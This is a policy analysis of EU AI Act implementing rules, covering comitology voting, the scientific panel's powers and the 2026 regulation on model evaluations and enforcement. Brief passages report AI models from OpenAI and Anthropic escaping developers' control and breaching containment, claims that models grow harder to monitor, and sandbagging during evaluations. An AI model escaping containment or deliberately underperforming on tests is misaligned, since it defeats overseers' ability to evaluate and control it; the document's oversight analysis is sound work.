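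The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the working of committees during 2013* gives the exception as one of the main reasons why drafts reached the appeal committee. Those drafts mostly concerned health and consumer protection, including genetically modified food and pesticides, and determined whether particular products could be sold. Some AI Act measures are similar. If the Commission set technical specifications for AI that controls machinery or helps doctors diagnose patients, it would be hard to argue that the measure did not concern human safety. A rule on how long the scientific panel's members serve clearly does not. A procedure for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because it regulates inspectors but its purpose is to keep people safe.

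The answer may do little more than delay a draft. If the exception applied to the vote in which Germany, France, Italy and Malta opposed a draft, the Commission could not adopt the draft at once. It would have to amend it or go to the appeal committee, which must meet within six weeks of the referral and deliver its opinion within two months of the referral. If the four governments voted the same way again, the Commission could adopt the draft, roughly three months late at most.

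The appeal committee gives governments a second chance to bargain, and the Commission has to decide in a more conspicuous setting whether to override them. According to a recital of the regulation, the Commission will try not to go against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee on particularly sensitive subjects. The recital's list of these subjects, which is not exhaustive, includes taxation, consumer health, food safety and the environment, but not AI.

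In practice, the appeal committee rarely settles anything. According to the European Commission, the committee discussed 22 drafts in 2023 and delivered no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted all 22. All but one concerned health and food safety. The pattern was similar in 2018, when the committee delivered no opinion on any of the 12 drafts and the Commission adopted 11, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that follows the European Parliament's files.

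The Commission does not welcome having to decide when member states deadlock. In summer 2016 the appeal committee could not reach a majority for or against extending the approval of glyphosate, a weedkiller, and the Commission had to decide without the member states' support. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, promised to change the rules "because that is not democracy", and the Commission repeated his words when it proposed a reform in 2017. Under the proposal, the appeal committee would have ignored abstentions when calculating majorities and published how each government voted. Parliament and the Council were still far apart on it in 2023.

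The complaint has some merit, because governments can abstain in committee and then blame Brussels for the decision. But the arrangement also suits a Commission that knows what it wants, because it can adopt its own draft when governments are divided. If the AI Committee split over a rule on access to models, the Commission would decide alone, which would give it more influence but also more of the blame.

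### What Parliament can do about an implementing act

Article 11 of the Comitology Regulation gives Parliament and the Council a right of scrutiny over draft implementing acts. If they adopted the main law together under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, either can tell the Commission at any time that a draft goes beyond the powers in that law. The Commission must then review the draft, but it can choose to maintain, amend or withdraw it, and must inform them of its choice.

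The right is non-binding and covers only the objection that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, which a bad or weak draft may not do. If Parliament thought the rules for the scientific panel made alerts too difficult, it would have to argue that the Commission had no power to set such a strict condition. Members can criticise a draft on its merits, but Article 11 does not then oblige the Commission to review it.

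In 2023, Parliament adopted eight resolutions under Article 11, all on drafts from the Commission's health and food safety department. It adopted nine in 2018. The Council adopted none in either year, which is unsurprising because its members' officials already vote in the committees. Parliament has no seat on them, so a resolution is often its most visible option short of going to court.

If Parliament believes that an adopted act exceeds the Commission's powers, it can ask the Court of Justice to annul the act. The act usually continues to apply while the case is pending. In the Fenix case, the Court upheld the disputed rule, which shows that judges leave the rule-maker some room to fill in details.

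### How often the committees say no

According to the Commission's annual report, 334 committees across all of its departments delivered 2,039 opinions in 2023, of which one was negative and 31 were "no opinion". The negative vote concerned the labelling of two food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew the draft. The Commission adopted 1,916 implementing acts that year.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanies the annual report on 2024, breaks down that year's committee work by department. In the 12 departments from agriculture to energy, committees delivered 248 positive opinions and one negative opinion, and in two cases delivered no opinion. The negative opinion came from the committee for the European Solidarity Corps, a volunteering programme for young people. These figures exclude health and food safety, which accounted for over half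 of the 2023 opinions, so the total for all departments could look somewhat more contentious.

The AI Committee was created in 2024, met once that year and delivered no opinions, so there is little evidence yet of how it will behave. Other committees in the Commission's digital department delivered 43 positive opinions that year and no negative ones. About half came from the committee for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That committee works under the advisory procedure, in which the Commission must take the "utmost account" of its opinion but can depart from it. The AI Act gives national governments more formal power over the Commission.

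A success rate this high may mean that governments barely check the drafts, or that the Commission has changed them beforehand to avoid a defeat. The regulation encourages the chair to make such changes, since members can propose amendments up to the vote. Much of the business is also routine. In 2023 committees held 650 meetings and ran 1,242 written procedures, in which a member can agree by not replying. Research funding alone accounted for 223 of those written procedures. The routine content is enough to explain why officials did not contest most of them, without assuming political influence.

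Blom-Hansen and Brandsma (2009) examined whether committee members bargain for their governments or work together as experts on a shared problem, and found evidence of both. Both bargaining and expert discussion can change a draft before the committee votes. A national expert who shows that a reporting form is unworkable may have more effect than one who threatens to vote against it, but neither's influence will appear in the voting statistics.

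National governments also influence delegated acts before any vote. The treaty gave them no committee for these acts, but the Commission consults their experts on every draft. In a 2012 article subtitled "How the European Parliament Lost the Implementation Game", Thomas Christiansen and Mathias Dobbels argued that Parliament had gained formal powers under the treaty and then lost ground in the detailed arrangements for using them. Counting vetoes would therefore miss a good part of what governments do under the AI Act. For example, national experts who persuade the Commission not to propose a higher compute threshold have more influence than a Council that tries to veto one and falls one state short.

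Some of this influence can be measured from the register of committee proceedings that the Commission must keep. It contains the draft on which a committee voted and the final draft that followed. Comparing the two shows what changed late, but not what changed before the Commission sent out its first formal version, or who asked for the changes.

### The two routes compared

| | Delegated act | Implementing act |
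|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Non-essential elements of the main law | Nothing in the main law; it can specify how to apply it |
| National officials' role before adoption | Experts advise | The committee votes |
| Who can block it | Parliament or the Council, separately | Member states in the committee, and finally in the appeal committee |
| Majority needed to block it | 361 of 720 members of Parliament, or 20 states with 65% of the population | 15 states with 65% of the population voting against |
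| What happens if opponents fall short | It enters into force after three to six months | The Commission may adopt it, sometimes only after an appeal |
| Parliament's binding power | Veto and revocation | None |

Governments need a smaller majority, counted by number of states, to block an implementing act than a delegated act. They also vote on every draft implementing act, whereas the Council can veto a delegated act only if someone organises an objection in time. A government worried about a technical oversight body can therefore intervene more easily through an implementing act. Parliament prefers delegated acts, but did not get one for the scientific panel.

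The routes also differ in how much outsiders can find out. The Commission's public register contains or references committee agendas, summary records, drafts and voting results. The Commission also publishes important draft implementing acts for four weeks of public comment, but it did this for only 73 drafts in 2023, equal to less than 4% of the acts it adopted that year.

The register does not routinely show how each government voted. The law firm Covington & Burling and one of its lawyers, Bart Van Vooren, sued after the Commission refused to release such votes. In June 2023 the EU's General Court accepted that the votes are part of the Commission's internal deliberations, which it can sometimes keep confidential, but annulled the refusal because the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission appealed. Parliament votes on vetoes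 in public sittings, and voters can usually look up how a member voted. Finding out how their government voted in the AI Committee may take a request for documents and perhaps a lawsuit.

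## How the AI Act's scientific panel was shaped by its implementing act

The European Commission published its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) for the scientific panel on 18 October 2024 and gave the public four weeks to comment. It then revised the text, obtained a positive opinion from the AI Committee and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), on 7 March 2025.

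Some revisions weakened the panel and others strengthened it. The table compares both versions with Article 68 of the AI Act. For the draft, it relies on passages quoted in consultation replies, mainly the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) and the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL).

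| | Article 68 | Draft, October 2024 | Final rules, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Independence from every AI provider | No "financial or other interests" in a provider | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence |
| Choice of chair | No rule | The panel recommends a candidate | The panel recommends a candidate and the Commission appoints |
| Tasking | No rule | The secretariat may choose who prepares opinions and alerts | The Commission assigns tasks after consulting the chair, but members can start alerts themselves |
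| Votes for an alert | Left to the implementing act | Qualified majority | Simple majority |
| Deadline for the AI Office to answer the panel's requests | None | None | Two weeks |
| Transparency | Public declarations of interests | No publication of the AI Office's decisions on alerts and requests | Public declarations, opinions and rules of procedure, but still no publication of those decisions |
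| National authorities | Support at their request | No separate article | The AI Office screens requests and must give reasons for a refusal |

### Who can become a member

The Commission retreated furthest on conflicts of interest. ICCL had praised the draft but wanted it to go further and make applicants ineligible if they declared any conflict. The final text instead bars experts from working for a provider or having a contract with one during their term, if this could affect their independence, and does not mention shares. An expert could therefore own stock in an AI company, or have left a job at one the week before the appointment, and still pass this test. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news summary, adds that the rules do not expressly treat work for rights holders or think tanks as a problem.

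The draft's ban on every "other interest" in a provider would have been hard to apply, though. Under the AI Act, any public or private organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if the system is free. A university that offers its own chatbot could qualify, so the ban might have excluded many academics. The Commission could have solved this by banning shares in, and recent employment with, the companies that make general-purpose models. Instead it relies on disclosure. Members must publicly declare their interests and those of close family, and the Commission must consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. Article 68 still requires independence from providers, and an implementing act cannot lower that standard, so a large shareholding might disqualify someone anyway.

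The implementing act covers a broader range of expertise than the AI Act itself. Article 68 of the AI Act refers to "scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI". The draft implementing act added applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, which the association of European actuaries supported (AAE, 2024). The final version also includes "sociotechnical" expertise and knowledge of AI's impacts. This breadth is easy to justify because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which a panel made up only of engineers would be poorly placed to judge.

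The Commission then narrowed the field again in its call for applications, which set the panel's size at 60, the maximum, and asked for expertise on general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025). That expertise suits the panel's main task but not its duty to help national authorities, which mostly deal with other AI systems. The AAE had already complained that the draft paid too little attention to that duty.

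Nationality quotas also limit the choice. The panel must include between one and three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), provided suitable people apply. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. In the European Commission's list of members, they hold 49. Every country except Liechtenstein has at least one expert, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. The other 11 members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

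The AI Act asked for fair geographical representation, so some quotas were to be expected. But up to half the seats now go to the best applicant from a particular country, who may not be among the 60 best overall. The computing society ACM objected to the upper limit for a similar reason in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), arguing that scarce expertise might exist only in certain regions. The final text lets the Commission depart from the quotas for individual countries if they would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The draft passage that the Future of Life Institute quoted had no such exception.

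Under Article 5 of the regulation, the panel's members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. LexisNexis therefore wrongly reported that the chair no longer needs the Commission's endorsement. The article does not specify whether the Commission may reject a recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The chair has some influence, since the Commission must consult the chair before it assigns work.

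The Commission may dismiss panel members for losing their independence or breaching confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss them for an unwelcome opinion. The Commission can still decline to renew their two-year terms.

### What the panel can do on its own

Most of the panel's powers need a certain number of members and then someone else's agreement.

| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | Who decides next |
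|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with companies or other outsiders | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for information from a model provider | 20 | The AI Office may refuse |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office investigates or closes it |
| Recommend a chair | 31 | The Commission appoints |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | The secretariat must agree |

The threshold for alerts is the clearest improvement on the draft. The Future of Life Institute argued that a qualified majority was too high a bar, since an alert does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class. If the draft's qualified majority had meant two-thirds of the panel's 60 members, an alert would have needed 40 votes. Under the final rule, it needs 31, a majority of all members, including those who do not vote. If 15 members are too busy to vote, 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%,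 must support the alert. That could be an obstacle, because most members have full-time jobs elsewhere.

The panel's rules of procedure could make it easier or harder to pass an alert. The regulation allows them to include a silence procedure, as in the AI Committee's written votes. If the panel used one for alerts, members who did not reply would help an alert pass. But the panel can adopt rules only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The AI Office also receives the alerts, so it has a say in how the panel votes on alerts sent to it.

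The final version also made clear that members may start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. The draft had let the secretariat appoint the people who prepared alerts, as well as those who prepared opinions. The right to issue alerts is of little use if the recipient chooses who drafts them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert must include the relevant facts, a justification and the provider's contact details.

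### What the panel can see

Article 91(3) of the main law already allowed the panel to ask the Commission to obtain documents from a model provider, if this was necessary and proportionate. The implementing act turned this into a procedure with five steps:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task.
2. At least 20 members authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
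3. The rapporteur shows that a refusal would prevent the task from being done, and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to send.
5. Once the provider has replied, the rapporteur explains how the panel will protect the information. The AI Office can still withhold it if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

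The two-week period starts only when the AI Office receives a complete request, and the Office can ask for more details at any time before it decides. It must give the panel reasons for a refusal and report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, usually two, may see the confidential documents, and only for a limited time. This fits badly with the voting rule for alerts, because if 31 members vote for an alert that rests on confidential evidence, at least 28 of them will usually be relying on their colleagues' account of it. Scientists are used to trusting a colleague's summary, but they can usually ask to see the data when they doubt it.

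A group of panel members who suspect a problem with a model can begin writing an alert without anyone's permission, but they may be unable to check their suspicion against the company's own test results. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask for documents, and the Commission can choose not to appoint one.

This part of the regulation is narrower than Article 68 suggested. The Commission filled in the conditions that the main law had left open by adding a threshold, a necessity test and two points at which the Office can refuse.

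### What the AI Office must do with an alert

Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers against the provider. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. If it acts, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

The deadline is useful because the AI Office breaks a rule if it leaves an alert undecided. But the regulation sets no consequence for missing the deadline. A default rule could have required the Office to send the provider an information request if it had not decided within two weeks.

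More surprisingly, the article on alerts does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, even though an alert needs the support of 31 experts. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The regulation also does not require the Office to tell the AI Board when it closes an alert.

The secretariat must publish members' names and declarations, the panel's opinions and recommendations (apart from confidential material), and the conclusions of hearings. The Future of Life Institute wanted it to publish alerts too, without naming the model or company, and asked for a public summary of what the AI Office decided. ICCL asked the Commission to publish the Office's reasons for granting or refusing requests. The Commission adopted none of these proposals. The final rules make public more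 than the declarations required by Article 68, but not the decisions that would show whether the panel's advice is followed.

### Support for national authorities

The article on national authorities seems to be a late addition, since every article after it is numbered one higher than in the draft. It requires the AI Office to give market surveillance authorities a practical way to ask for the panel's help. The Office has two weeks to assess a request, and if it approves, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

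Article 68 provided for this support at the authorities' request and did not mention any screening. Under the new article, an authority in a small country now has a place to send its request and a right to a reasoned answer. But the AI Office can refuse the request if the experts are too busy, and the Office's own requests compete for the same experts' time.

### Pay and the secretariat

The Commission pays experts only when they serve as a rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Members who write an alert on their own initiative are unpaid, although the Commission covers travel within the limits of its budget. Not paying for alerts avoids the suspicion that members wrote them for the fee, but it also gives members a financial reason to work on the AI Office's questions rather than their own.

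The joint secretariat gives the panel administrative help that Article 68 did not guarantee. It also manages conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the rules. The panel has no staff of its own, so an expert who wants to examine a model that the AI Office considers safe may have to do the groundwork alone.

### The case for and against the AI Office as gatekeeper

The Commission defended the limits on information mainly by citing trade secrets. A provider's documents may describe how it trained a model, which competitors could use, and where the model's defences are weak, which attackers could use. The panel has 60 members in dozens of institutions, and some may later work for AI companies. If a document leaked, the provider would probably blame the Commission for having demanded it.

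The other argument is workload. The AI Office had about 140 staff in 2026, and every request takes time to draft, send and analyse. Without a filter, a few enthusiastic members could take up much of the Office's capacity. A panel of part-time academics is also not well placed to allocate experts among 27 countries.

In response to the first argument, ICCL said that the EU treaties already bind panel members to professional secrecy, and proposed deleting the references to trade secrets. This is persuasive for the AI Office's first decision, whether to request documents from the provider. The documents go to the Commission, whose officials have the same duty of secrecy, and the panel sees nothing until the Office grants access. Access has its own security check, so trade secrets are a weak reason not to request the documents, though they are a reason to handle them carefully.

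The workload argument is better, but the rule that 20 members must support a request already deals with much of it, because a request backed by a third of the panel is unlikely to be frivolous.

A harder problem is that the AI Office may be judging criticism of its own work. Suppose it has reviewed a model and found nothing wrong, and the panel then wants documents to check whether the model is dangerous. The officials who decide on the request have an interest in the answer, even if they act in good faith. Letting the panel send its own information requests would solve this, but it would give outside experts a power over companies that the AI Act reserves for the Commission. Requiring the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, and to publish them after a delay, would be a much smaller change and would not expose trade secrets if the Office wrote them carefully.

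### The panel's first six months

The Commission advertised for experts in June 2025, closed applications on 14 September and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, almost 15 months after adopting the rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

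The panel's most visible contribution came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control. Its members discussed the incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, at the special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to both companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

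This is real influence on an investigation, and the Commission mentions no vote by 20 members in its account. If the AI Office simply invited questions, the panel avoided the five-step procedure. An invitation is faster, but it works only while the Office wants the panel's help.

In November the chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the advisory forum to discuss how the three bodies could work together. On 23 November, nearly six months after its members were appointed, the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. Members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office presented its priorities for scientific input and invited members to propose topics of their own.

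By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported a qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that the threshold is too high, because the AI Office was already investigating the most serious known incidents and an alert about them would have added little. The regulation also does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the panel could have issued one that the AI Office closed without the public finding out.

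## How the rules for testing AI models changed between draft and adoption

If the scientific panel sent an alert and the AI Office took it up, the next step could be to test the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents it has collected are not enough. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API (application programming interface) lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access. If 3% of the provider's turnover is less than €15 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, according to a law firm's blog post,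 WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Both articles leave the procedure to implementing acts, including how deep access may go, how the Commission judges an expert's independence and how long a company has to answer an accusation. The Commission published draft rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The AI Committee backed the revised text, and the Commission adopted it on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers had started eight days earlier, but the gap did little harm because the AI Office made its first formal requests two weeks later and sought information, not access to a model.

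### How much access the testers can demand

PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, quoted much of the draft, which let the Commission ask for API access, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour). The Commission could also ask to inspect and modify the system's state during a test, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

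Industry groups objected to this list. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted API access to be the preferred method and called employee-level access a "dangerous precedent". BSA (2026), a software lobby whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted source code, weights and employee-level access removed from the list. It also complained that the draft did not require access to be necessary for the purpose of the evaluation. Outside the technology industry, the Actuarial Association of Europe, whose profession uses these models, shared some of this concern. Its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) suggested limiting access to what is necessary and proportionate.

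The final regulation adds the sentence "The access requested shall be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation." This is less than the critics wanted. In EU law, a measure is appropriate if it can achieve its aim, and necessary only if nothing less intrusive would do. The new sentence therefore does not require the Commission to show that API access would have been insufficient. EU institutions must respect proportionality in any case, so a provider could still argue in court that API access would have been enough.

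Nothing was removed from the list, and the article became stricter for providers in other respects. Access "may include but is not limited to" what the provider's employees have, so employee-level access can no longer be read as the maximum. Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. The summaries of the draft by PPC Land and by Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* mention neither clause. Without these clauses, a provider could have formally complied by giving testers an interface too slow for thousands of test runs.

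### Why testers want more than an API

A tester with only API access can observe a model's behavior but has trouble establishing its full capabilities. If a model refuses to answer a question about making a biological weapon, for example, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

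When METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it noted that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk (2026) cites this case in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Uuk also cites a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues, which found that outside evaluators typically work through an API and cannot examine a model's weights or internal activity.

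A tester with the weights can look at the activity inside the model while it answers, and can retrain it briefly to see whether hidden abilities emerge. BSA objects to weight access partly because anyone who can retrain a model can also repurpose it. It cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways to attack a developer's defences and steal weights. The danger is real, but BSA itself suggests reducing it by letting testers work in a secure environment while the developer keeps custody of the model. The regulation allows this, because each access decision sets its own conditions and need not demand a copy of the weights. BSA is less convincing when it includes controlled API access among the methods that would fully meet the AI Office's needs, since METR's experience suggests that it would not.

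Uuk also asked for the rules to explicitly grant access to versions of a model without its safety measures, since these show the upper limit of its abilities. The Commission did not add this. It could still argue that a provider offering only the public version was imposing a constraint that impeded the evaluation, but an explicit clause would have made that argument unnecessary.

### Switching off the logs

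Under the draft, the Commission could require a provider "to disable and remove" any logging that would record what the testers did. The aim, which Uuk supported, was to prevent a company from watching the tests and adapting its model to them. CCIA Europe wanted the power deleted because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them against cyberattack, and logs are part of that protection. BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on in advance.

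The Commission kept the power to make a provider switch off its logging but dropped the words "and remove" from the draft, so the regulation no longer mentions removing the logging.

The actuaries warned that if the Commission fined a company on the basis of a test and the company disputed how the test had gone, the company's logs might not exist. The Commission would then have to rely on its own records, which the regulation does not require it to keep. Even if the Commission did keep a log, the company might have trouble seeing it, because its right to read the case file excludes the Commission's internal documents. If the regulation had required the Commission to record every test and hand over the record with its preliminary findings, the tests would have stayed secret while they were running, and the company could still have checked the record afterwards.

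### Who may do the testing

The draft told the Commission to consider an expert's ownership links, shared staff and resources, and contracts with providers over the previous 12 months. Uuk thought this list too narrow because it left out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. The draft also required no declaration of interests, although the Commission's rules for the scientific panel did. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years.

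Uuk proposed phasing in stricter rules because few people can evaluate these models and many of them work for the companies that build them. Until August 2028, industry staff could have become evaluators regardless of past ties, with stricter limits afterwards. In both periods, experts would have been barred from working for a provider for 12 months after an appointment.

The final text requires experts to make the same declaration of interests as members of the scientific panel. The Commission must check for contracts over "at least" the previous 12 months and consider earlier evaluations the expert carried out for it. The Commission did not add funding, computing power or advisory roles to these checks, and it did not restrict later employment. The lack of any rule on later employment is hard to justify, because outside lawyers and technical experts who read the case file for a provider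 must report any job with that provider or its competitors for three years after the investigation. The Commission's own testers, who may have worked with the model's weights, have no such duty, although they remain bound to secrecy.

CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert. They may now submit "reasoned observations", and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. That is a high bar, but the right has some practical value because a company may know of an expert's ties to a competitor that the Commission has missed.

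Experts must also follow Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which requires authorities to protect the data they collect and delete it when they no longer need it. CCIA Europe had asked for a duty to delete data and had complained that the draft ignored this article. Someone probably inserted paragraph 4, which contains the reference to Article 78(2), late in drafting without updating a cross-reference. The clause on ending an appointment refers to providers' observations under paragraph 4, but these are in paragraph 5.

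The regulation lets the Commission appoint members of the scientific panel as testers directly, without a call for applications, despite objections from the lobby group CCIA Europe. The group argued that the AI Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. This is true of the panel as a body, but Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to choose its independent experts from the panel. The group's concern about impartiality is stronger. A member who voted for an alert about a model could later test the same model, and the regulation's independence criteria cover ties to companies but not earlier opinions.

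Direct appointment could let panel members see considerably more. The panel can only ask for a provider's documents, and the AI Office can refuse, whereas a member whom the Commission appoints as a tester can work with the model itself. But the Commission decides whether to appoint anyone, and the duty of secrecy would prevent that member from sharing the details with the rest of the panel.

### Can an implementing act create interim measures?

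Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. There must also be a prima facie finding, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. Uuk strongly supported the power because failures in one model can spread quickly to every product built on it. CCIA Europe wanted it deleted, but the Commission kept it unchanged.

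CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law on policing products, provide for such measures only against AI systems. It concluded that Article 5(3) would be invalid because an implementing act cannot extend the main law. The Fenix ruling supports the rule about implementing acts, but the claim about models is only partly right. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply. But the Act does not mention provisional orders based on prima facie evidence.

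The dispute is therefore about whether Article 5(3) specifies a power that the Act already contains or adds a new one. The Commission has a useful precedent. In 1980, in a case about the manufacturer Hasselblad's refusal to supply the British retailer Camera Care, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that without this power, the Commission's final decisions might come too late to be effective. That reasoning also applies well to AI, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

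Two points favour CCIA Europe. First, legislators expressly included interim measures in two 2022 laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest technology companies, so their absence from the 2024 AI Act could be deliberate. Second, the regulation's legal basis is the Commission's powers to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but Article 5(3) applies only before those proceedings open, and a ban on selling a model is not an evaluation. This second objection seems to me harder to answer. For public safety reasons, Uuk wanted interim measures to be available during proceedings as well, which would also have given the power a somewhat firmer legal basis.

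As a fallback, CCIA Europe asked for a right to be heard before such an order. Article 5(3) does not include one, but Article 94 of the AI Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation. These include a hearing before a measure takes effect or, if the case is too urgent, afterwards. Since interim measures are for urgent cases, the hearing could often come afterwards.

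The weak legal basis could also affect enforcement. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders, so a careful Commission would probably cite Article 93 in the order as well. A company that received an interim order could ask the EU courts to annul it and argue that Article 5(3) is invalid. Whether Article 5(3) is valid may therefore stay unsettled until the Commission issues such an order.

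### Time to reply and the overall score

A provider has to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined. The draft set a minimum of 14 days for this, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The final minimum is 21 days, and the Commission can set a longer period or extend it on request.

The Commission kept the 50-page limit on a company's reply, although CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive it. The limit is less harsh than it sounds, because 50 pages hold nearly 40,000 words at the maximum of 4,700 characters a page, and evidence in annexes does not count. The Commission also did not grant BSA's request for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, which are both standard in EU competition cases and would have made a greater difference to a company's defence.

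The table compares the main requests with the regulation's 15 articles and annex.

| Request | Who asked | Final regulation | Granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete interim measures | CCIA Europe | Unchanged | Not at all |
| No employee-level access | CCIA Europe, BSA | Kept, and no longer a possible ceiling | Not at all |
| Model access only as a last resort | CCIA Europe | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims | In part |
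| Delete the logging power | CCIA Europe, BSA | Kept without "and remove" | In small part |
| Four weeks or more to reply | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days | In part |
| Waivers of the page limit | CCIA Europe | None | Not at all |
| A right to object to experts | CCIA Europe | Providers may comment | In part |
| No direct appointment of panel members | CCIA Europe | Kept | Not at all |
| Experts must delete data | CCIA Europe | Required through Article 78(2) of the AI Act | In full |
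| A say in how providers share real-time data | CCIA Europe | The Commission may invite proposals | In part |
| Limits on reopening closed cases | CCIA Europe | "At any time" deleted, but no time limit | In part |
| Public declarations of interests | Uuk | Same declaration as panel members, no separate duty to publish | In part |
| Count funding, computing power and advisory roles as ties | Uuk | Not listed | Not at all |
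| A 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards | Uuk | None | Not at all |
| Removal of experts who lose their independence | Uuk | The Commission may remove them | In part |
| Published summaries of test results | Uuk | None | Not at all |
| Confidentiality for complainants | Uuk | No specific protection | Not at all |
| Interim measures during proceedings too | Uuk | Only before proceedings | Not at all |
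| Access to versions without safety measures | Uuk | Not explicit, but no constraints that impede testing | In part |

CCIA Europe obtained one of its 11 requests in full and six in part, while Uuk obtained none of eight in full and three in part. These counts leave out the parts of the draft that Uuk already supported. Uuk specifically supported five features that CCIA Europe opposed: broad access, the logging power, interim measures, a hearing for complainants before the Commission closes a case, and the rules on time limits for fines. The Commission kept all five, but added the sentence about appropriate access and removed two words on logging.

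The lack of protection for complainants could keep useful information from the AI Office. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the office, but the model's owner could respond by raising prices or cutting off the company's access. The company therefore has good reason to keep quiet, even though it may know more about how the model fails in practice than any outside tester. The regulation protects "other confidential information" as well as business secrets, so a complainant could ask the Commission to treat its name that way, but it would have to take the risk before knowing whether the Commission would agree.

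### The next draft: cases against AI systems

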